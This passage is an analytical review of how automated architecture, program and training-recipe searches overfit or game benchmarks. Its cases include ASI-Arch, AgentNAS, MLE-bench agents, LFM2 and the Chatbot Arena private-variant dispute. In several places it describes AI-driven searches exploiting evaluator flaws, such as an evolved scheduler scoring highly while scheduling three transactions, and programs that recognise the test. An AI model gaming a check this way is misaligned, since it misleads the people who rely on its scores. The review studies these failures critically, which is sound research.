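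A design's benchmark score at 20 million parameters barely predicts its score at 340 million. Across the 100 entries with results at both sizes, the correlation is about −0.06. The top scorer at 20 million, HyenaMAFR, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million, slightly less than the average margin for designs on the list. The top scorer at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at 20 million.

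Training loss was a much better guide, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a design's loss at 20 million parameters and its loss at 340 million. The likely reason is that every token of text contributes to the loss, while a benchmark question contributes only one right or wrong answer, and models this small are close to guessing on many of the questions.

These correlations cover only designs that had passed both rounds of selection. Leaving out the failures narrows the range of scores, which usually weakens a correlation. The small models' benchmark scores may therefore still have helped to remove bad designs, but they were almost no help in finding the best of those that passed.

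Testing bigger models doesn't remove all the luck either. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but lower at 1.3 billion, almost entirely because it scored 6.6 points lower on one benchmark, BoolQ.

### Transfer to other designs and other problems

Xu, Liu and colleagues also had their system summarize what the 105 designs had in common as a set of rules and apply those rules to three other families of architecture at 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA, which started with the lowest score and ended roughly level with the unmodified versions of the other two. Each figure compares a baseline with one selected variant on the search benchmarks, so the results are better evidence that the rules work in other architectures than that they work on other tests.

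*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, extends the method beyond architectures. It repeats the figures of 105 architectures and 0.97 points, so they don't count as a second confirmation. Its new experiments searched for ways to clean training data, which raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points, and for reinforcement-learning algorithms, which beat a standard method by up to 12.5 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. The 12.5-point gain is the largest of several, so some of it is likely to be luck.

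They also applied their system to predicting which drugs bind to which proteins. The design it found improved the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, by 6.94 points in "cold-start" tests, which use cases unlike those in the training data.

### Ten runs instead of one

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closer to a proper held-out test. Its system, AgentNAS, chooses designs only by their validation scores and never receives a test score. A language model first designs up to 160 architectures for a task. The system then divides the best one into up to 20 slots, writes up to eight alternatives for each slot, and uses a conventional evolutionary algorithm to try up to 160 combinations.

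AgentNAS had the lowest test error on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying heart recordings to predicting the results of chess games. These figures come from one run per task. On six of the tasks, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process with ten random seeds and compared the language model's best design with the one that evolution made from it. Five of the six report errors as percentages:

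| Task | Average test error before evolution | Average test error after evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| CIFARTile (tiled images) | 10.34% | 9.09% |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Language | 1.64% | 2.10% |

Evolution produced statistically significant improvements on the first three of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues checked carefully. On NinaPro and Language, it lowered the median validation error but not the test error. On the sixth task, a fluid-flow problem, it lowered neither.

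The repeats also show how misleading a single run can be. In the original run on Spherical, evolution cut the error by 6.4 points, from 45.08% to 38.71%, but the average cut over ten seeds was 2.2 points. On Language, the single run reached 0.49%, beating the best published result of 2.08%. The ten-run average was slightly worse than that result, at 2.10%, so at least one of the 11 wins depended heavily on luck.

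On the language task, the first architecture that the language model proposed had a test error of 0.32%, lower than that of any design the search later selected. The search then cut the error in its short validation runs from 9.98% to 5.98%, while the selected design's test error rose to 0.85%. Even in the ten full runs, validation errors were around 7% and test errors around 2%. Test errors so far below validation errors suggest that the validation and test data differ systematically. Theories of overfitting usually assume that they don't. Bertran and colleagues, for instance, assume that the validation data and the cases the model will later be used on come from the same source. If the sources differ, a search can make a design worse for its real purpose without overfitting to particular validation items.

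### Stronger search, more overfitting

One experiment suggests that better search algorithms lose more of their advantage on held-out data. Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, measured the accuracy of 208,537 small image-recognition networks so they could replay many searches without retraining. They compared random search, two evolutionary algorithms and a simple local search, which goes through a network one part at a time and keeps whichever option scores best. All four looked for networks that were both accurate and fast.

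Early on, the better of the two evolutionary algorithms was ahead of local search on the validation images, which guided the search. When Den Ottelander and colleagues scored the same networks on separate test images, local search led both evolutionary algorithms between 100 and 18,000 evaluations. They attribute this to overfitting. The evolutionary algorithms were better at finding networks with high validation scores, and some of those scores were high partly by chance.

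Random search did worst on both sets of images, mainly because it rarely drew fast networks, so these results don't show that weak search is best. After 100,000 evaluations, the test results of local search and the evolutionary algorithms did not differ significantly. A second experiment, in a space of 104 billion networks, gave a similar result, though with only six runs per algorithm. The accuracies came from networks with shared weights, and in the first experiment nobody trained the networks separately. In that experiment, the test images could reveal overfitting to the validation images, but not errors caused by sharing weights.

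### Research agents on Kaggle competitions

The gap between validation and test scores also appears when agents write whole machine-learning programs. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its final submission's test score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. During the search, the agent can measure its programs only on validation data.

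*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, cites an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues that measured the effect of this gap. The agents had evidently written programs that scored better on the test than the ones they submitted, because their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen the program with the best test score instead of the best validation score.

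Part of that difference comes from luck rather than overfitting. Medals are awarded on the test score, so choosing a program by its test score also selects for luck on the test. Suppose an agent has ten equally good programs, each with an independent 20% chance of a medal. Choosing by validation score can't raise the chance above 20%, because no program is better than the others. Choosing by test score wins a medal whenever any of the ten would, which happens 89% of the time. Programs by one agent on one dataset are less independent than this, so the real effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

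In *MLE-bench*, the success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight, but the eight attempts count as a success if any one of them earns a medal. An agent without access to the test scores would still have to choose which attempt to submit.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked whether the agents really overfit. In earlier systems, agents often reported their own scores, which bugs could inflate, and different programs might be scored on different random splits of the data. Their agent, AIRA2, scores every program on the same data in a separate environment, hides the correct answers, and makes the final choice on data the search did not use. On 30 of the competitions, it outranked 81.5% of the human entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. The best earlier agent reached 72.7%.

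The AIRA2 paper concludes from its ablations, which removed parts of the system one at a time, that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the apparent overfitting. Test scores kept rising up to 72 hours, which fits this conclusion, since an agent fitting itself to the validation data should do worse on the test the longer it searched. The lead over earlier agents is weaker evidence, because AIRA2 also runs eight experiments in parallel and uses agents that can debug their own code.

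Noise and memorization both make the chosen program look better than it is, so telling them apart matters more for fixing the problem than for interpreting a score. Consistent splits and sound measurement can remove much of the noise without any new data.

### Evolution against independent sampling

A search based on feedback carries the risk of adaptive reuse. Asking a language model for many independent solutions and keeping the best is simpler, and is subject only to the much milder limit for a list fixed in advance. Evolutionary search therefore needs to find clearly better solutions to justify the extra risk.

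Comparisons of evolutionary search with independent sampling usually give both methods the same number of proposals. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favors evolution. In the paper's experiments, an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent solution used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary proposals use more because their prompts contain the program to improve and some earlier programs. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts.

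One study compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, two in geometry and three in computer systems design. With the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly lower in one of those 12. In the other three, it was 23% to 28% higher. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. On that problem, improving a good solution evidently keeps raising the score, whichever evolutionary method is used.

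The largest reported advantage was false. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolutionary method scored five times as high as independent sampling, but its program scheduled only three of them. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs from both methods' results, the advantage was 2%.

Removing the false results mattered more than comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals. Without those results, evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal proposals and 7% with equal tokens, so counting proposals had exaggerated a small advantage.

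The comparison may also understate what evolution can do. Oved and colleagues had only enough independent solutions to match about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. At that point independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so they call their margins lower bounds. Even a lead of a few percent can be large. On the task of packing circles into a square, the average single run of the weakest evolutionary method scored only 3.4% below the best of forty runs of the strongest, so a 4% lead over independent sampling is larger than that gap.

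A companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), shows how unstable such rankings are. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud servers, the method that came last with one run came first when they kept the best of forty. More runs also mean more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. Only two of one method's forty runs found the most extreme form of the scheduling exploit, so a single run would probably have missed it, but keeping the best of forty would have selected it.

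Other recent comparisons also found that elaborate search methods have little general advantage. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million generated solutions. None was reliably best, and the more complex evolutionary procedures generally did worse than simpler ones. Their baseline always modifies the best solution so far, so this is evidence against complexity rather than against feedback. *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 machine-learning research tasks, found that an agent using this greedy approach nearly matched the best of the more sophisticated agents. In AgentNAS, random search and evolution each won on three of six tasks when they chose from the same slots. The language model had already settled most of the design by deciding what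 the slots could contain.

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, giving each 120 attempts. ASI-Arch's best design averaged 35.0% on the benchmarks, and OpenEvolve's best averaged 34.05%. But 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, against 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, so the comparison is between the best of about 45 designs and the best of about 10. Producing more valid designs is an advantage. However, if scores vary by about one point between designs, as they did among the 105, having more designs would by itself account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.95-point difference, even if ASI-Arch's designs were no better on average.

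The ASI-Arch paper doesn't compare the search with 1,773 independent proposals from the same language models, so it is unclear how much ASI-Arch gained from using its own results. The paper reports that the number of successful designs grew at a nearly constant rate throughout the search, and presents this as evidence that more computing power will reliably produce more discoveries. But independent sampling would also produce a constant rate. If the system had been learning from its experiments how to design better architectures, successes would probably have become more frequent as the search went on.

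## When searching on a benchmark counts as gaming it

If a score that is quick to compute proves a poor guide for a search, the natural remedy is to search directly on the tasks that matter. Liquid AI, which makes small language models for phones and laptops, did this for its LFM2 models. Its earlier search system, STAR, judged designs by perplexity and by the size of the cache, the memory in which a model stores what it has read so far. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) states that these proxies "do not transfer reliably" to task scores or to speed and memory use on real devices. For LFM2, the company trained each candidate on the same dataset, scored it on more than 50 internal evaluations, and measured its speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop. It discarded candidates that were too slow or too large, then ranked the rest by how far they improved on the best available trade-offs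 between quality, speed and memory.

Liquid AI gives no figures to show that the old proxies failed, and its earlier results fit that claim only loosely. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun et al., 2025) searched for designs with low perplexity and few parameters, then tested eight of them on benchmarks that the search had not used. Seven beat both a standard Transformer and a hand-designed hybrid. The claim and this result are compatible if perplexity separates good designs from mediocre ones but ranks the good ones badly.

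In the STAR experiments, benchmark scores were independent evidence that the search had worked. The new method selects for task scores, so a high score on those tasks partly reflects that selection. How much this affects LFM2's published results depends on which tests were in the suite.

### The contents of the suite

Liquid AI's account of the search lists kinds of evaluation, such as knowledge recall, instruction following, mathematics and tool use, but doesn't name any benchmarks. Its launch post, *Introducing LFM2*, gives scores on seven public benchmarks and says the company calculated them "using our internal evaluation suite". The company describes the tests that guided the search in nearly the same words. This suggests that those tests overlap with the seven benchmarks but doesn't prove it, because "suite" can also mean the software that runs the tests.

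The evidence of overlap is stronger for a later stage. After training, Liquid AI merged several versions of each model and chose the best results using "selected public benchmarks" for knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and multilingual ability. It reports the text models' results under the same four headings. So even if the architecture search used only private tests, Liquid AI probably used some of the published scores to select the final models. The company also removed training examples that matched or paraphrased benchmark questions. This makes it harder for a model to memorize answers but doesn't stop benchmark scores from influencing which version the company releases.

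The technical report added five public benchmarks to the original seven, which allows a rough check. The table shows LFM2's average lead in points over similar models on each group:

| Comparison | Seven launch benchmarks | Five added later |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B against Llama-3.2-1B | +13.5 | +11.1 |
| LFM2-1.2B against Gemma-3-1B | +9.0 | +1.1 |
| LFM2-1.2B against Qwen3-1.7B | −0.6 | −14.8 |
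| LFM2-700M against Qwen3-0.6B | +6.7 | −3.3 |

LFM2 does worse on the later group in every comparison. Tuning for the first seven benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in the skills tested. The later group has more hard mathematics, where the Qwen models, trained on more than three times as much text, are strong. The comparisons are also between whole models with different training data, so they can't isolate the effect of the architecture search. Liquid AI itself published the less flattering results.

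The evidence on speed is better. During the search, the company measured candidates on a Galaxy S24 Ultra. It later tested the finished models on a Galaxy S25, which has a newer processor. On a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, LFM2-1.2B processed 335 tokens per second, compared with 229 for Llama-3.2-1B and 140 for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma-3-1B was faster, at 377. The speed advantage over most rivals therefore held on a phone that was not used in the search, though the two phones are closely related.

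### The argument from few bits

There is a good case that this is ordinary model selection. Developers have to choose a design somehow, and those who ignore task scores will choose by something less relevant. People who want an assistant on their phone want it to follow instructions and answer quickly. A test of instruction following is closer to that than perplexity is, and a speed test on the phone measures what they want almost directly. Liquid AI found that improving the objective in this way mattered much more than the details of the search space or the search algorithm.

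The choice of an architecture can hold only a little information about individual test questions. LFM2's three smallest models, for example, each have six attention layers and ten short-convolution layers. There are 8,008 ways to arrange the two types across the 16 layers, so the arrangement carries about 13 bits of information.

However many rounds the search runs and whatever it learns from the scores, it has to end with one of these 8,008 layouts. The list is fixed before testing starts, so the bound for a fixed list applies even though the search is adaptive. If a design takes b bits to describe, there are at most 2^b candidates, so the term ln M in that bound, B · √(ln M / 2N), is at most b · ln 2. With 13 bits and 10,000 questions, the limit is 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The real search also chose the types of layer, their widths and other settings. If the whole design took 100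 bits, the limit would be 5.9 points. Liquid AI's account of the search does not include the size of the search space or the number of questions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual limit.

The argument is sound for a search over a short list of options, but it weakens quickly as the search can choose from more options. An agent that writes 1,000 bytes of new code makes a choice of up to 8,000 bits, which raises the limit to 53 points and guarantees very little. Such a search may still be safe if its useful discoveries fit into a short description, as they did in Bertran and colleagues' experiments with 32-token prompts, but someone has to check whether they do.

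The argument from counting the bits in an architecture also assumes that information about the test can reach the model only through the architecture. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes three routes described in earlier research: training and test examples can share a source, test examples can be near-duplicates of training examples, or developers can query the same test repeatedly. Counting bits limits only the information that leaks through repeated querying. Training data can carry any number of test answers into the parameters, however simple the architecture is.

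Searching on a benchmark makes its score the target of optimization, which is one objection to the practice. The score can then no longer serve as an independent check on the search, but this doesn't by itself make the score inaccurate.

A second objection, also correct, is that selection favours candidates whose scores are inflated by chance. The effect is modest when the test is large and the design space is small, but it can still matter when margins are narrow. For example, LFM2-1.2B beats Qwen3-1.7B by only 0.9 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

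The third objection, that a suite may reward familiarity with the form of the test, is the strongest, and counting bits doesn't address it. In the example of causal Goodhart, the choice of whether to add multiple-choice drills to the training data is one bit, so with 10,000 questions, luck can add at most 0.6 points to the winning score on average. The drills might still raise the score by several points, and that gain would reappear on new multiple-choice questions. It might disappear only when someone asked the same questions in another form.

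### Practice for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measures the effect of training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test involves while preparing a model for it. A developer might, for example, add question-and-answer examples to the training text. The paper distinguishes this from training on the test data, which is widely regarded as wrong. Under its definition, developers who choose training data by comparing benchmark results, as the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 did, are implicitly training on the test task. An automated search over training recipes makes such comparisons more often.

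Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they show that it distorts comparisons. They tested 56 language models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the formula

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

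where C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they gave every model the same practice, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. Next, the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, which recreated a similar gap between them and the rest. That gap also disappeared when both groups were trained on the task.

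Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the form of the questions. The ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks normally don't include a list of options in the prompt. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and takes the most likely one as its choice. In this form, newer models had no significant advantage. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a large advantage appeared, about the size of the one on MMLU. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the advantage there disappeared. The newer models had evidently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

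Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K. Older models could catch up with newer ones given enough of this training, but someone who downloads a newer model and uses it without further training still gets one that is better at mathematics. The same training can therefore improve a model for its users and mislead a researcher who wants to know which design learns best. Liquid AI, for example, found it useful to train its small LFM2 models directly on tasks such as function calling, where a model issues commands to other software. This helps customers who need function calling, but it makes a comparison with models that had less of this training a poor guide to the merits of the architecture.

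Unequal practice on the test task is less of a problem in an architecture search if every candidate trains on the same data, as Liquid AI's did. Some designs may still learn the test format faster than others, and the search would then favour them for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors recommend giving every model the same large amount of task practice before comparing them, which would reduce this advantage. This requires extra computation and a good supply of practice material, which many tasks lack.

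Giving all 56 models the same training for the task moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. A search that kept only the top few designs before this training could easily discard the ones that rank best after it.

### Choosing among private variants

A company can also do by hand what an automated search does, by preparing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and

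chance that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over three months. The researchers found no unreleased variants from academic laboratories.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much luck could contribute, in which the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores still inflates the result. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals,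 each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Keeping the better of two identical copies then adds about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 adds about 22.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators reply that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimate a gain of only 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points instead of 11, which more votes could explain. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive after the release, because those votes were not used to choose the variant.

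*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the operators' side of the dispute, separates lucky scores from real differences between variants. It argues that only the luck is a bias, because part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. This is a good defence of searching on a benchmark in general, and it corrects a flaw in the simulation, which mixed luck with real differences.

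But fresh votes correct only for luck, and a variant can be the voters' favourite without being better at anything else. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 2025 news report, describes how Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard and then puzzled users, who found it worse than models ranked below it. One possible explanation in the report is that the leaderboard version was slightly different from the public one and "optimized for conversationality". More votes on that version would have measured its popularity more precisely without revealing anything about the public version.

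Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain from training on the leaderboard's data. They trained three copies of a model with identical settings but different shares of Arena conversations, and compared them with another model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. MMLU served as an outside test:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
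| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena. LMArena fairly replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the experiment isn't definite evidence about human votes. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the Arena's for ordinary models, but the agreement might not hold for a model trained to do well on one of them. MMLU is also an odd choice of outside test. A model could become much better at conversation without learning any more facts, so a flat MMLU score doesn't show that the gain is specific to the Arena. Votes from people on a different site, with different prompts, would have been a better check.

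LMArena and its critics disagree partly about what there was to disclose. LMArena points out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the critics worked. It publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which it regards as a protection against companies reporting their best test result. The software developer Simon Willison objected that if a company can test dozens of variants and release the top scorer, publishing only that score hides the selection from everyone else.

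Willison is right about this, because even readers who know that private testing is allowed can't correct a score without knowing how many variants the company tried. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's (2025) policy also limits the leaderboard to generally available models, which addresses the complaint about Maverick more directly.

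### Four questions behind one word

People who argue about whether something is gaming often disagree about different things. One of them may mean that the improvement is illusory, another that the company should have said how it chose the model, and a third that somebody cheated. It helps to ask four questions separately:

- Does the gain transfer to tests and conditions that the search did not use?
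- Do the developers report the search benchmark as evidence of ability?
- Did they disclose that they searched on it?
- Did anyone intend to mislead?

Benchmark gaming is raising a score in ways that don't raise the target capability in proportion, while presenting the score as evidence of that capability. Whether this has happened depends only on the answers to the first two questions. Disclosure determines whether readers can allow for the problem. Intent determines how much blame the developers deserve, but a company can publish a worthless score without meaning to mislead anyone, or mean to mislead and happen to release a better model.

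The table applies the questions to four cases:

| Case | Transfer? | Search benchmark reported as evidence? | Disclosed? | Intent to mislead? | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed search on a reported benchmark | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, if the gain doesn't transfer, but readers can't tell |
| Disclosed search with a held-out test | Measured | Sometimes, beside the held-out result | Yes | No sign of it | No, if the claims rest on the held-out result |
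| Product tuned for a stated task | Needed only for new examples of that task | Yes, but only for that task | Yes | No sign of it | No, unless the developers claim general ability |
| Program that recognizes the test | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes, in the code or its comments | Not necessarily | Yes, when the special code produces the gain |

An undisclosed search is the hardest to judge because its score may be sound. Suppose two teams each try 1,000 designs on the same benchmark and their winners both score 82%. One team publishes the number of designs and the size of the test, and the other publishes only the score. Their models may be equally good, but readers can estimate how much the search inflated the first team's score and have no reason to suspect that the second team's is inflated. A vague disclosure, such as a remark that public benchmarks guided development, is only slightly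 better than none.

A held-out test shows whether a gain transfers, provided that its results don't lead to another round of changes. The whole gain doesn't have to carry over. The ASI-Arch paper reports results on its search benchmarks and on six new ones separately, so readers can see that the average gain was smaller on the new ones and judge its significance themselves.

Whether tuning for a benchmark is harmful gaming depends on what people claim the score represents. Tuning a product for a stated task is harmless. A company that sells software for reading invoices should select the design that reads invoices best, and nobody is misled if that design is poor at other tasks. The gain still has to hold for invoices that the search has not seen. The score becomes misleading when the company presents it as a sign of general document understanding.

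A program that recognizes the test can be gaming it even if nobody meant any harm, as may be true of the specialized kernels in Gallego's experiments. A user whose job falls outside the special cases still gets slow code or a wrong answer. Calling this gaming is a judgement about the score and leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

LFM2 is closest to a product tuned for a stated task. Its speed carried over to a newer phone, Liquid AI was open about searching on internal evaluations, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead. But the company also uses public benchmark scores to claim broad ability, and it probably used some of those benchmarks to choose the released models. The scores deserve less weight than if the company had kept those benchmarks out of model selection, but the evidence doesn't justify calling them gamed.

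The case against Meta's leaderboard score is stronger. Meta apparently released a different version from the one that earned the score, so the score was weak evidence about the public model even if luck didn't inflate it. Meta may have had an ordinary reason to test a more conversational version, and the number of variants it tested privately doesn't show whether it meant to game the leaderboard.

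Liquid AI could remove much of the remaining doubt about LFM2 by naming the evaluations that guided its search and its choice of final models. Readers could then give more weight to the published benchmarks that played no part in either.

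## Keeping part of the evaluation out of the search

Researchers who want to search on a benchmark and still have an independent check can divide their tests into a search set and a confirmation set before the search begins. The search can use the search set any number of times. Afterward, the researchers choose a few finalists and score each of them once on the confirmation set. The confirmation tests cannot have shaped any of the proposals, so the choice among the finalists is the only selection that can inflate the scores. With five finalists and 10,000 questions, the bound for a fixed list limits that inflation to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale.

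The protection lasts for one decision. If the researchers pick the winner by its confirmation score, that score becomes a search score, and they need a third set for an unbiased figure. The same is true if disappointing confirmation results lead them to adjust the search, because the confirmation set will then have influenced the next winner. Researchers can easily do this without noticing, since reading a result and then fixing a "bug" doesn't feel like training on the test. A team that expects several rounds can split its held-out data into several sets in advance and use one per decision, but each set will be smaller and its scores noisier.

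### What a confirmation costs

Suppose that two models each get about half of their questions right, and that the new one is truly one point better. If each model answers N questions of its own, each score has a standard error of √(0.25/N). The variances add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(0.5/N). For one point to equal two standard errors,

0.01 = 2 · √(0.5/N), which gives N = 20,000

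Each model therefore has to answer 20,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks contain. Even then, the researchers have only about a 50% chance of seeing a difference of two standard errors, because the measured difference will fall below the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 40,000 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions costs much less. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between the scores, so the noise comes only from the questions on which the models disagree. If they disagree on a share q of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/N), and the number of questions needed is 40,000 · q:

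| Both right or both wrong on | Questions needed for a one-point difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 85% | 6,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 |

The first row assumes that the models' mistakes are independent, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. The second uses the average agreement that Mania and colleagues found between ImageNet models. Designs from late in a search often differ by one small change, so they may agree even more. Even at 85% agreement, detecting a gain of 0.29 points, the average for ASI-Arch's five designs on new benchmarks, would take about 70,000 questions.

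Comparing more finalists also takes more questions. To compare five of them with a baseline at the same overall risk of a false alarm, the researchers should require a gain of about 2.6 standard errors instead of 2, which takes about two thirds more questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If a design's score has a standard deviation of half a point across training runs, the researchers must train each design at least twice for a one-point gain to reach two standard errors, even with unlimited questions.

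### Measuring the noise first

It is better to find out before the search than after it that a test is too noisy. Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, learned this from a system in which a language model evolves programs that rank hotels for Expedia users. The system scores each program on a small set of past user queries. The researchers then score the chosen programs on about 60,000 queries that the system never used. The main measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant hotels come first.

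In the first campaign, the language model could change only the training objective. The search scores improved steadily, but on the held-out queries the best evolved objective beat its starting point by 0.0002, indistinguishable from zero. Ordinary tuning of a standard method did better. Most single components of the objective changed the score by less than 0.005, while the margin of error in the search was 0.007 to 0.009, so the system was mostly selecting objectives that scored well by chance. Increasing the number of scoring queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain on held-out data.

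Before the second campaign, Patel and Patel added what they call a headroom gate. They measured the noise, built one candidate by hand from published work, and would start the search only if that candidate's gain was at least 2.5 times the noise. The new search space covered whole pipelines of features, models and ways to combine them, and it passed the gate. This time about 70% of the search gains carried over to the held-out queries. The best of three runs beat the tuned baseline by 0.0057, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073. That run also had the best search score, so its lead doesn't come from choosing the winner by its held-out score.

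The gate is a sensible precaution, but it can only be as good as the hand-built candidate. A search space might fail it because nobody has yet thought of a design that would do well in that space.

A comparison on held-out data can still be unfair if one system is better tuned than the other. When trained on the full dataset, one evolved pipeline beat a baseline tuned on the small dataset, 0.4490 to 0.4349. Retuning the baseline for the full dataset raised its score to 0.4544, which put it ahead. The pipeline won again, with 0.4619, when it got comparable settings. All of these scores come from held-out queries, but Patel and Patel had already used held-out results to judge the first campaign and plan the second, so the queries were no longer fully independent of their decisions. This probably did little harm, because there were 60,000 queries and few decisions. They also submitted each system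 once to the hidden test of a 2013 competition, where the pipeline would have placed 20th of 340 teams and the baseline 30th.

### Three roles for benchmarks

Anthropic has built a larger system of this kind for training recipes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that look for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work on one fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposes a recipe, trains the model for about half an hour and submits the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents never see the test questions or run the scoring.

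The benchmarks have three roles:

| Role | Tests for each fault | What the results decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | Three to five on that fault | Which recipes lead the search |
| Held-out | One on that fault, hidden from the agents | Nothing during the search |
| Capability | The same three on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Which recipes to disqualify |

For each hill-climbing benchmark, the evaluator works out how much of the gap to a perfect score the recipe has closed:

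closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. If the result on any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero, so a recipe can't get a positive score by improving on one benchmark alone.

The hill-climbing score rose for all ten faults. On the held-out benchmarks, the recipe with the highest search score beat the untrained model in all ten cases. This would be very unlikely if the search had found only noise, but a count of wins doesn't show how much of each gain carried over.

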